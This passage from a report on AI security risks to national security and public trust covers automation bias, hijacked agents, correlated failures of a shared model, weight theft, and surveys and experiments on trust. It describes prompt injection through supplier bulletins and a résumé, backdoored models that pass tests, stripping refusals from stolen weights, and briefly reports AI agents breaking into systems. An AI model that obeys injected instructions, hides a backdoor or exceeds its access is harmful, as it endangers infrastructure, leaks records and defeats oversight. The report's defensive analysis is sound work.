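An 8.3% error rate is encouraging if somebody else checks the work. If a second person independently made the same mistake at the same rate, both would accept the bad advice only about 0.7% of the time (0.083 × 0.083). In the ship case, however, the later readers received a finished report and at first trusted it without going back to the evidence, so more readers like them would not have added another check.

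The experiment is weaker evidence about experienced officers or real intelligence work. The cadets were volunteers, and nobody's life was at stake. In the easier rounds, the cadets could see the features they needed to verify the advice, but an analyst cannot look inside a ship's hold. Kahn and colleagues did not test errors of omission, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove West Point's training caused the difference.

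Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that their adviser, whether AI or human, had been extensively tested. They also cite earlier research that found people make more such errors with a system that is nearly always accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Since a backdoored model can pass its tests, its users would have good reason to trust it when the backdoor is triggered.

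Speed and small staffs also reduce the chance that somebody will notice a problem. With the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help identify targets, a US Army corps needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes how the military missed a note saying that one target was a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

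### Hijacked agents in agencies and infrastructure

An outsider who hijacks an agent in a public agency gains whatever access the agent has. The most likely harm is a leak, which becomes a national security matter if a foreign intelligence service can learn from the records whom to recruit, which ships are on patrol or what analysts are searching for. Such a leak requires the same three permissions as the port authority leak, and the agency can prevent it by withholding any one of them. Researchers have demonstrated leaks of this kind on commercial products, so it takes little inference to conclude that one could happen at an agency.

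More has to go wrong for an exploited weakness to cause physical damage. Suppose a regional electricity company uses an AI agent to read its suppliers' technical bulletins and adjust settings at its substations.

1. An attacker slips an instruction into a bulletin, and the agent obeys it. The company could have a conventional program extract the few numbers it needs, so that the agent never reads the text.
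2. The agent can send commands to the control network. The company could let data flow out of that network but not in, and have an engineer enter any changes.
3. The equipment accepts the command. Separate protective devices that ignore the agent could refuse settings outside safe limits.
4. Operators do not notice, or cannot take over. Independent gauges and regular practice at running the substations by hand would help.
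5. The failure spreads to neighbouring networks or lasts long enough to close hospitals and water plants. Spare capacity and backup generators could prevent that.

Official guidance recommends much the same. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies tell operators to understand AI's particular risks, ask whether a given use needs AI, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a safe fallback. They warn against letting language models make safety decisions and favour designs that send data out of the control network without opening a permanent way in.

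The guidance makes operators responsible for safety, but they differ greatly in what they can afford. One respondent to IST's survey thought the highest-risk targets were "under-resourced operators of essential services", such as water, rural power and municipal systems. A large utility may have engineers on shift who can run a plant by hand, while a small one may have bought the agent because it has too few engineers.

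No publicly known attack has damaged physical equipment by hijacking an AI agent. Hijacked email assistants are weak evidence that an attacker could cause a blackout where the operator keeps agents off the control network, because the attacker would still have to break into that network by conventional means. The evidence becomes stronger with each permission that operators give agents to save labour.

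### One flaw in a shared model

Suppose 100 agencies use 100 different AI systems, and each system has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. Now suppose the same agencies all use one model, which has a 1% chance of a flaw that makes them all fail together. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases:

100 × 0.01 = 1 per year

The chance of many failures at once is very different. For independent systems, the chance that exactly k agencies fail is C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k agencies from 100. Adding up the results for every k from 10 to 100 gives:

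P(10 or more fail) ≈ 0.000000076, or about 1 in 13 million

With the shared flaw, the chance is 1 in 100, about 130,000 times as high. An agency can't see this danger in its own record, because its risk is 1% either way. A government that looked only at past years might prefer the shared model, since 99% of years would pass without any failure, compared with about 37% with independent systems.

Even a small amount of shared risk matters. If a tenth of each agency's risk came from a flaw they all shared, and the rest were independent, the chance of ten or more failures would still be about 1 in 1,000.

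Buying from several suppliers can make failures more frequent but less widespread. If four unrelated models each served 25 agencies, at least one model would fail in about 3.9% of years. A failure affecting ten or more agencies would therefore be more likely than with a single model, but it would usually leave 75 agencies working. All 100 would fail together only about once in 100 million years. That trade-off suits a government that can cope with losing a quarter of its agencies' systems but not all of them.

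Real models are not so independent. Attacks that work on one model often work on others, as Gray Swan's contest showed, and developers train on overlapping data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The lab found that English-language items from the pro-Russian Pravda network had grown from 37 to about 40,000 in a year. It also got Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to reproduce a Russian state media article on "biolabs" almost word for word.

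The audit shows that propaganda reaches a common source of training data and that a model can memorise it, but not that the growth in Pravda material changed a model's behaviour. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the growth the lab measured.

It is unclear how far governments depend on the same models. CNN's sources said that parts of the US government use different AI systems with different rules, but a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. These accounts could both be true if many separate products run on a few underlying models. Respondents to IST's survey worried that a government without its own technical experts depends on vendors whose claims it cannot check.

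A flaw can cause national harm only if it lies in the model that agencies share rather than in one agency's settings, if an attacker reaches many agencies before the supplier repairs it, and if those agencies have no backup. Governments could reduce this risk by installing updates in stages, so that a corrupted version reaches a few agencies first, and by keeping a second system or a manual procedure for essential work. An advantage of sharing a model is that one repair, if the flaw can be repaired, can protect every agency.

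### Stolen model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels for developers, each named for the strongest attackers it would probably stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
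- Level 4 stops most routine operations by the leading state hacking services.
- Level 5 stops most of the operations to which those services give top priority.

The levels help show whether a developer's protection matches the attackers its model will attract. In 2024, the highest level still called for measures that nobody had fully developed.

One useful defence against the theft of a model's weights is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them, because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. At one megabyte per second, copying it takes more than 11 days, which gives the developer time to notice. The limit does not help against an insider who can walk out with a disk, so developers also need to restrict who can reach the weights and require two people to approve a copy.

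The best-documented recent espionage case involved an insider, former Google engineer Linwei Ding. In January 2026 a US jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets for China's benefit. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that he took more than 2,000 pages covering Google's chips, networking technology and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. A developer that fails to stop an employee from taking designs may also fail to stop one from taking model weights, though weights were not among the secrets described at the trial.

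Chinese companies are also accused of copying models without breaking in. Kelley (2026) reports in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation. Distillation means sending a model large numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reports that US officials regard this as copying intellectual property. The agencies alleged that distillation saves the companies money and gets their products to market faster, according to CNN reporting carried in Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026).

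Distillation produces an imitation of the original model, with different weights. It requires no access to the developer's machines, so even Level 5 protection of the weights would not prevent it. Developers instead have to look for customers who ask a suspiciously large number of questions. The public evidence for state-linked copying of AI is fairly strong, while the theft of a leading model's weights remains a reasonable fear.

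Stealing an AI model would gain a thief less time than the cost of training it suggests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. If open models trailed by six months and a thief needed two months to steal a new model and get it running, the advantage would last about four months. The thief would also need enough chips to run it. US and Chinese models are also close in performance, with a gap of roughly 3 points, down from 17 in 2023, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues.

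Some of the gains last longer. A developer can monitor for dangerous requests and block the customers who make them, but it can't do either with a stolen copy, and the thief can retrain that copy to remove its refusals. The lead may also matter more than the average suggests if the stolen model has a dangerous ability that the developer has withheld from the public.

For attacks on AI systems themselves, the most important gain from stealing a model's weights may be knowledge of the model, which lets an attacker prepare white-box attacks without alerting the owner. If many agencies use the same model, the attacker can use one stolen copy to develop attacks against all of them. To limit the harm at this stage, agencies need to assume that an attacker has a copy. They could move sensitive work to another model, withdraw permissions from their agents and test again for attacks that depend on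 the stolen weights.

### What national security practitioners think

IST surveyed 111 US practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026, after sending 350 invitations. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey had more than 70 questions about threats, military uses, policy and forecasts, with optional sections for specialists in cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons.

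When asked to name the three greatest AI threats to US national security, 72% of respondents chose adversaries' misuse of AI, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next at 51%. Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems, the option closest to the four routes, tied for third at 39% with humans gradually handing over control to AI. These categories overlap because an adversary could misuse a model by stealing or jailbreaking it. The ranking therefore does not show that respondents considered vulnerabilities a minor issue.

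Their more specific answers fit the ship case well. In the military section, 62% put AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command among their top three concerns. Of the 42 people who answered the nuclear section, 62% each put erroneous or ambiguous AI-assisted recommendations and automation bias under time pressure in their top three. Nearly all respondents (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule alone would not stop a false warning from misleading the person who decides.

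None of the 42 people who answered the survey's cybersecurity section was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace. About half (48%) said it depended entirely on how the system was built. In the full survey, 59% of respondents named speed of response among the most significant gaps in US defences against AI threats, ahead of legal frameworks (48%) and coordination between government and companies (38%).

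These are informed opinions from a sample that may lean towards concern. IST recruited through its own professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people who already considered AI an important issue were probably more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute supported the project and has campaigned to prohibit superintelligent AI until scientists agree it can be built safely. All the respondents were based in the US and saw the answer options in the same order. A larger sample chosen in the same way would have the same bias, although the report's foreword presents the sample's size as a guard against bias.

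The foreword also overstates one of the most striking results by claiming that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. This was true of 61% of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. Most of the others declined to name a figure for at least one of the two.

The survey closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Respondents' low confidence in regaining control therefore cannot be a reaction to that disclosure, and they might be less confident today.

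## Why would public trust depend on security, and what do surveys show?

The practitioners in IST's survey work in AI policy and risk. Most people who rely on an AI system cannot inspect it, so they judge it by its reputation and the company that runs it. In theory, this makes trust depend on security. A breach gives people reason to doubt both the system and its operator, and buyers who cannot recognise a secure product will not pay extra for one.

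Surveys support only part of this argument. Most people worry about what AI will do to the security of their data, but their trust in AI correlates much more strongly with their confidence in laws and institutions than with these worries. When one security company surveyed people about their biggest concern with AI, about ten times as many named wrong answers as named a threat to their devices or accounts.

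### Ability, honesty and goodwill

Much research on trust starts from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), in which the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whose actions one cannot control. They argued that trust depends on judgements of the other party's ability (can they do the job?), integrity (are they honest, and do they keep to principles one accepts?) and benevolence (do they care about one's interests?).

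They were writing about people in organisations. With an AI system, the judgement of ability is mostly about the system, and the other two are about its operator. If a clinic's AI assistant sends a patient's notes to a stranger, the patient learns that the system could not protect them. If the clinic had promised that notes would never leave its own computers, or if it waits four months to tell her, she will also doubt its honesty. Doubt about honesty is harder to repair, because she has only the clinic's word that it has fixed the fault. The breaches and ignored privacy settings at OpenRouter's providers gave some customers reason for both doubts.

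The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that people lose trust faster than they gain it. A security failure is a visible event, so people notice it more easily than a year without one. People also give bad news more weight and find its sources more believable. Those who have lost trust then tend to avoid the contact that might restore it.

Slovic's evidence included a study in which 103 students rated how 45 imaginary news items about a local nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news had much more effect than good news. The only good news with a substantial effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained the legal power to close the plant. This suggests that outside control can build trust even when a clean record does not.

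The study is weak evidence about AI. The students reacted to invented events at a kind of plant that many people fear. Part of the difference may come from the choice of items, since a cover-up is bigger news than a year without accidents. People who use a chatbot every day also benefit directly from it, which may make them more forgiving.

### When buyers cannot see security

The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how hidden defects can drive good used cars off the market. The same reasoning applies to AI products when buyers cannot check their security.

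Suppose a secure product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to make, while an insecure one is worth 40 and costs 30. Half the products on sale are secure. Buyers know this but cannot tell which ones, so the most they will pay is the average value:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70

Secure sellers would lose 10 on every sale at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers realise that only insecure products remain, and the price falls to 40. Insecure sellers still make a profit of 10. Every buyer would have paid more than 80 for a product known to be secure, but nobody can buy one now.

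The outcome depends on what buyers believe. If they think a share q of the products is secure, they will pay 40 + 60q. Secure sellers need at least 80 to stay in the market, so q must be at least two-thirds. If buyers believe that 70% of products are secure, the price is 82 and secure sellers can stay. If a breach at one company lowers that belief to 60%, the price drops to 76, and even secure sellers that were not breached lose money. If trust also falls faster than it rises, as Slovic argued, the market would be slow to recover.

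Credible assurance would change this by letting buyers tell secure products from insecure ones. If a tester never made mistakes, buyers would pay 100 for a product that passed, leaving its maker 20 before paying for the test. If the maker could instead earn 10 by selling insecure products, the test would have to cost less than 10 to keep it from switching.

Certification can work even if the tester makes some mistakes. Suppose the test passes every secure product and 20% of the insecure ones. Out of 100 products, 50 secure and 10 insecure ones pass. Five in six approved products are secure, so buyers will pay 90, and makers of secure products can still afford a cheap test. If half the insecure products passed, the price would be 80, and makers of secure products would have nothing left to pay for testing. A seal that every seller could buy would leave the price at 70. Certification schemes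 for AI would therefore need to catch most insecure systems. This is hard because a model that resists known attacks may fail against new ones.

AI differs from used cars in some ways. Akerlof's sellers know which cars are bad, but an AI company may not know that its own system is insecure, as Dragos's test showed. Many chatbots are also free, so their price cannot fall. And the buyer may not be the person harmed. For example, a clinic chooses its assistant, but patients are harmed if it leaks their notes, so the clinic may value security less than they do.

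The example also assumes that buyers care about security. A secure product costs 80 to make, so if it were worth only 60 to buyers, nobody could sell it at a profit, even with perfect labels. Opinion surveys are a rough check on whether buyers care.

### What people were asked

Gallup and Bentley University, a US business school, regularly poll Americans about business, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the latest results. Pew Research Center (2026) published the full questions and answers from its US survey. In Britain, the consumer organisation Which? asked people to explain their worries in their own words and reported the results in *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI*.

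The University of Melbourne's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey, covering at least 1,000 people in each of 47 countries. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped pay for it and has some interest in the results because it advises companies on AI, although the university's researchers did the work independently. F-Secure has a clearer interest in the results of its *Digital Trust Report*, because it sells security software to consumers.

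| Survey | Who and when | Question or topic | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | US adults, 2026 | "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" | 27% "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 |
| Gillespie and colleagues | 48,340 people in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | "How concerned are you about these potential negative outcomes of AI?" | 85% at least moderately concerned about cybersecurity |
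| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, 17 to 23 February 2026 | Whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI)" will make your personal information more or less secure | 71% less secure, 3% more secure |
| Which? | 2,074 UK adults, 13 and 14 May 2026 | Worry about the security of the data they share, and about how businesses use AI | 72% worried about data security, 69% about AI |
| F-Secure | 10,000 consumers, 2026 | "Biggest concerns about the security or safety of using AI assistants" | 42% inaccurate answers, 4% risk to device or accounts |

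### Many people worry about security

Gillespie and colleagues asked people about 13 possible harms from AI. Cybersecurity problems worried the most people, just ahead of losing contact with other people (83%). Some 44% said they had experienced or observed cybersecurity problems from AI. Concern about the risks was similar in rich and poorer countries, but trust differed greatly.

Pew's 71% is harder to interpret because Pew did not ask which threat respondents meant. They may have been thinking of chatbots that leak what users tell them, or of criminals who use AI to break into an ordinary bank database. The second is a reason to improve the bank's security rather than to distrust chatbots.

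The answers to Which? suggest that people link hacking with data more than with AI. Just over half of those worried about the security of their data mentioned hacking, theft or scams. Some had been victims, and others named companies whose breaches had been in the news. When people explained their worry about businesses using AI, about a third expressed general distrust, often without giving a reason. Others mentioned mistakes, misuse by companies or criminals, convincing fakes, or the frustration of dealing with a machine. The main themes did not include attackers deceiving or breaking into a company's AI system.

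Many people have probably never considered that a stranger's email could hijack an AI agent. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% said chatbots and fewer than 0.5% said AI agents. The public's opinions in early 2026 were therefore mostly about systems that answer questions, and they are a poor guide to what people would think of an agent that could be hijacked.

### A small fall in trust

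Gallup asked about businesses using AI "responsibly", according to the exact wording given by Bentley University. The question does not mention security, and "responsibly" could cover anything from protecting data to not firing people.

Gallup interviewed 3,007 adults between 5 and 12 May for the 2025 survey. If the 2026 sample was about as large, the fall from 31% to 27% is probably not due to chance, but Gallup describes it as slight. Views changed most among adults under 30. The share with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%.

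The longer record does not show trust falling faster than it grew. Trust rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, about five points a year, then fell four points in one year. This is a weak test of Slovic's claim, because a yearly average mixes the effects of many good and bad events. Gallup also published the figures in July 2026, which The National points out was before the disclosures that OpenAI's agents had got into government websites and posted ChatGPT users' images online.

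Pew found no similar change when it asked about companies. In February 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. This does not contradict Gallup's findings, because both Pew surveys came before Gallup's 2026 results appeared. Together, the surveys show that trust was already low and has changed only modestly.

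Forrester's *Consumers Are Using AI — But They Still Don't Trust It*, a summary of its 2025 surveys, reports an even lower figure, with 15% of US adults trusting companies that use AI with customers. Comparing this with Gallup's 27% would tell us little about any trend, because the questions differ. Forrester also found that people who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI trust its answers more but are also more likely to see it as biased or a threat to society. Teaching people about security weaknesses might therefore make their trust better informed without raising it.

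Low trust has not stopped people using AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Between the two surveys, Pew changed its question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one. The older wording should have counted more people, so the real rise was probably at least as large. Gillespie and colleagues found that 46% of respondents worldwide were willing to trust AI systems, while 72% accepted their use at least moderately.

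### Safeguards seem to matter more than fear

Gillespie and colleagues also used a single statistical model to estimate how closely trust is linked to each of several beliefs. A larger number means a closer link, and a minus sign means trust falls as the belief grows stronger.

| Belief or characteristic | Link with trust |
|---|---|
| Laws and safeguards are adequate, and institutions will use AI in the public interest | 0.62 |
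| AI will bring benefits | 0.23 |
| Knowledge of AI and training in it | 0.11 |
| Concern about the risks of AI | −0.08 |

Trust in turn had a link of 0.43 with acceptance of AI. Concern about risks had a small direct link with acceptance (−0.05) and an indirect link through trust (−0.08 × 0.43), for a total of about −0.08. Safeguards and institutions had a direct link of 0.17 and an indirect link of 0.62 × 0.43, for a total of about 0.44.

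People rank cybersecurity as their top concern, but their level of concern hardly predicts whether they trust AI. This is only weak evidence against the claim that trust depends on security. The measure of concern combines all 13 harms, including job loss and damage to the environment, so it doesn't show whether concern about hacking in particular affects trust. Concern is also so common that it does little to distinguish people who trust AI from those who don't.

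The figure for institutions may be too high, because one of the statements behind it was that there are "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable" with AI, and agreeing with that is close to saying that one trusts AI. Security may also matter through this belief, since people who think the rules protect them from breaches would count as confident in the safeguards. Gillespie and colleagues call these beliefs "drivers", but they state that their models show associations and do not establish causes. People who already like AI may think better of the laws around it.

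The survey gives some direct support for assurance. On average across the eight protections it listed, 83% agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if the protection were in place. The most popular was the right to keep one's data out of the system (86%). Assurance by an independent third party, the protection closest to the tester in the market example, came last at 74%.

The statement did not mention a price, so people could agree with it without giving anything up. In the market example, buyers have to pay at least 80 for a secure product when an insecure one sells for 40. Expert approval did much worse when F-Secure asked people what would most increase trust in AI that gives security advice, apparently allowing one answer each. Clear privacy promises came first with 34%, while proof that trusted security experts had reviewed the product got 6%. Most people seem to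 welcome independent checks, but few put them first. Assurance might still work through hospitals, banks and public agencies, which can employ someone to read a test report.

### Wrong answers or hackers?

F-Secure's ranking of concerns is the strongest survey evidence against the idea that security determines trust. F-Secure asked about "security or safety", which should have made people think of hackers, but their top concern was still inaccurate answers. Another 13% chose not being able to see where information came from, and only 7% chose the AI company gaining access to their personal data.

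F-Secure, a security company, has a commercial interest in this finding. Its report advises phone and broadband companies to offer their customers AI-powered security help, and its head of research describes people's doubts about accuracy as "a clear opportunity" for the company and its partners. The finding therefore needs support from researchers with nothing to sell.

Pew's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) covers the half of Americans who never use one. Concern about how their personal information will be used was a major reason for 54% of them, and doubts about accuracy were a major reason for 45%. The most common major reason was lack of interest, at 60%.

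The question format probably explains some of the difference. Pew let people give several major reasons, while F-Secure's percentages add up to 100, which suggests that each person gave one. Someone who worries most about accuracy and almost as much about hacking would count only under accuracy in F-Secure's results. Pew also surveyed only non-users, many of whom may have stayed away because of privacy fears. The two surveys are compatible if accuracy is the more common top worry among users and data protection matters more to non-users.

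A survey by another vendor, Thales, which sells security and identity products, suggests that people become more cautious when AI can act for them. *The AI Trust Paradox* (Paganini, 2026), an article by a Thales marketing specialist, reports that 77% of consumers were uneasy about AI "helpers" acting on their behalf online. Only 7% would be happy for an agent to transfer money, but 34% would let one cancel unused subscriptions. People may fear that a criminal could hijack the agent, or just that it will pay the wrong person.

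The article's claim of a 70% gap is less convincing. It subtracts the 23% of consumers who trust companies that use AI to handle their data from the 93% of technology managers who use or plan to use generative AI, but the two groups answered different questions. A manager can plan to use AI without trusting it, as many consumers do.

### What surveys cannot separate

Security and privacy concerns overlap in most of these answers. A person who expects AI to make her information "less secure" may fear that someone will steal it or that the company will sell it. Better defences would help only against theft, but the consumer group Which? found that many people worry about companies selling their data.

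Security is also hard to separate from accuracy. If someone has poisoned a model's training data or planted false pages for a chatbot to find, the user sees only a wrong answer. Comiter argued that even experts may be unable to tell that an attacker caused it. Some of the people in F-Secure's 42% could have seen the results of an attack without knowing it, although ordinary errors are surely far more common.

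Worry about jobs is another possible explanation for the fall in trust that Gallup measured. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade rose from 73% to 79% in the same year. Among adults under 30, whose trust fell most, it rose from 62% to 75%. Marco Marabelli, a professor of information systems at Bentley, links young people's attitudes to fears about work and the environment, and does not mention security. The timing fits his explanation but does not show that fear for jobs caused the loss of trust.

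Some people distrust AI companies whatever their products do. In a June 2026 CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69% of Americans trusted the companies developing AI "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. These answers reflect whether people think the companies mean well. A company with perfectly protected systems could still act against its users' interests, for example by designing a chatbot to keep people online for longer than is good for them.

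Adding more questions to a survey would help only a little, because people often cannot say which of several worries changed their mind. To isolate the effect of security, researchers have to show similar groups of people the same AI system, vary only what each group is told about its security, and compare their reactions.

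## Do security failures and assurances change what people accept and use?

News of a cyberattack lowers trust in some experiments but not in others. People who experienced an attack in a simulated self-driving taxi trusted the taxi much less immediately afterwards. There is less evidence that failures or assurances change what people use. In one survey, most regular chatbot users had several worries but kept using chatbots, and about half of the non-users said that even a strong security guarantee would not persuade them to start. Organisations seem to be more cautious, at least about AI agents.

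### Reactions to news of an attack

Much of the research concerns ordinary hacking and confidence in government, so it bears on AI only indirectly. One survey followed a real attack in September 2020, when ransomware (software that locks data until the victim pays) disabled computers at Düsseldorf University Hospital. The hospital sent a patient who needed emergency surgery to another city, and the patient died soon afterwards. The survey began a week after news coverage peaked and covered 707 people in the surrounding state. *Trust at Risk* (2024) also analyses their answers.

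The researchers compared people who knew about the attack with people who did not, matching the two groups on characteristics such as age and income. Those who knew were less confident that the government could prevent future attacks, by 0.2 points on a six-point scale, though the true difference could be from almost nothing to nearly 0.4 points. Who heard about the attack was not random, and people who follow stories about hacking may have trusted the government less to begin with.

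The researchers put the fall down to emotion: dread lowered confidence more than anger raised it. Their own figures don't support this. Knowing about the attack went with 0.493 points more anger and 0.163 points more dread. Each point of anger went with 0.135 points more confidence, and each point of dread with 0.370 points less:

anger: 0.493 × 0.135 ≈ +0.07

dread: 0.163 × (−0.370) ≈ −0.06

The two effects almost cancel out, so something else must explain the fall.

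*The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust* (Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti, 2024) reports experiments in the United States (607 people), Britain (594) and Israel (627). The experiments exposed participants to simulated attacks on critical infrastructure and found no loss of trust in the government's ability to protect people. In the US, trust rose, apparently because the attack made people angry. Experiments of this size could have missed an effect as small as the one in Düsseldorf, but missing a small effect would not explain the rise in the US.

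Trust in a particular technology may be more fragile. *Cyberattacks Shake Voters' Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party* (Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 3,000 US voters around the 2024 presidential election. Each participant watched one randomly assigned report: fictional news of an attack on election systems, fictional news of an attack on something unrelated, such as the power grid, or a neutral report. Both kinds of attack lowered trust in the election. Belief in an accurate count fell by nearly twice as much among people who had voted on digital machines as among those who had voted by post. The article does not give the average fall, and the results were still under peer review in June 2025. Voters did not choose their voting method at random, so the machines may not explain the larger fall.

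If the same spillover happens with AI, a breach at one company could also reduce trust in its competitors. The effect would probably differ from person to person. In *Fear over facts*, Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital and found that respondents interpreted the attack largely in line with what they already believed.

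Shandler worked on studies with opposite results, so the disagreement is not between separate groups of researchers. IGCC's *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* describes his group's experiments on about 10,000 people in four countries. It presents damage to trust in government as a hidden threat of cyberattacks. The results from Britain, Israel and the US suggest that this damage is far from automatic. It is also unclear how long the damage lasts. The Düsseldorf survey questioned each person only once, so it could not show whether confidence recovered.

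### Hacked taxis and hijacked assistants

People may react more strongly to an attack they experience themselves. Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, put 50 people in the passenger seat of a driving simulator for three trips in a driverless taxi. One trip was normal. On another, the taxi changed its route without explanation. On the third, the passenger's tablet froze and displayed a demand for money to continue the journey. The order varied between participants, and they rated the service after each trip on scales from 1 to 5.

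| Average rating | Normal trip | Unexplained route change | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Feeling of safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Confidence in privacy | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Intention to use | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

These effects are large. Trust fell by 0.63 points after the route change and 0.80 after the ransomware, while participants' trust scores on the normal trip typically differed from the average by about half a point. The difference in trust between the two attacks could be due to chance. Intention to use the service was clearly lower after the ransomware, although it was no better than neutral even after the normal trip.

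The experiment cannot show how much of the fall was due to concern about security. Nobody told the passengers that the route change was an attack, so some may have taken it for an ordinary fault, and there was no trip with an ordinary fault for comparison. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* comes closer to separating the two. Its 38 participants experienced both ransomware and a turn signal failure, and lost more trust after the ransomware. However, a ransom demand is also much easier to notice than a failed turn signal, which may explain some of the difference.

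Both experiments measured short-term reactions. Alam and colleagues gave out their questionnaires in a five-minute break after each trip, and most of their participants were highly educated people under 31. UNSW's *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles* (2025) makes a much stronger claim, that most people tested in Britain and Japan would never get into a self-driving car again after a hack. But these people were predicting their own behavior, and they may feel differently when they have no other ride. The article's support for a long-term loss of trust also includes a study still under review.

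Users of AI assistants may not notice an attack. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with secretly compromised AI agents. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé made the agent favour a particular candidate. When the only warning was a disclaimer at the start, participants noticed anything questionable in 8.6% of cases and correctly identified the attack in 2.7%. The paper describes the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it also reports that 85 of the 303 noticed an attack, so the figure probably refers to individual tasks.

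A permanent reminder on the screen raised the detection rate to 20.0%, and alerts that interrupted the work raised it to 25.0%. The alerts worked best when the answer was easy to check. In a web search task, detection rose from 9.8% to 50%, but in an email task it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Only 60 people received the alerts, so the figures for individual tasks are imprecise.

The attack could not lower the trust of people who missed it, and in this experiment they often reported trusting AI agents more afterwards. In a much smaller study, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), 15 people worked with a chatbot that gave some wrong security advice. Their trust in it varied with how well they knew the task and how confident they were in their own judgement. The sample is too small to estimate how often users would follow such advice.

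Many people trust an AI system as much as before even after learning of a problem with it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users about chatbots' tendency to invent facts. Their trust was unchanged in 49% of cases, slightly lower in 20% and much lower in 31%. Two participants said they had cut back their use, while another had become suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. The study covered invented facts rather than attacks, though the two can look alike to a user.

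### Would a guarantee persuade people?

A choice experiment is a good way to test a security label. Researchers offer people pairs of products, such as two baby monitors, that differ at random in their price and in whether they carry the label. If adding the label raises a monitor's chance of being chosen as much as a £10 price cut would, people value the label at about £10. The same method would work for a certificate on an AI assistant. The experiment measures what people think the label is worth, which may have little to do with how secure the product is, and they may put a higher value on it when they are not spending their own money.

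F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) reports an April survey of 1,500 people in the US and Britain. Of the 280 who did not use chatbots, 51.4% said they would not use them even with a strong security guarantee. The margin of error is about six points, so the true share could be slightly under half. The question was hypothetical, and the survey had no comparison group that was offered something else, such as a more accurate chatbot. F-Secure is a security company, so it had little to gain from finding that a guarantee would not persuade about half of these people.

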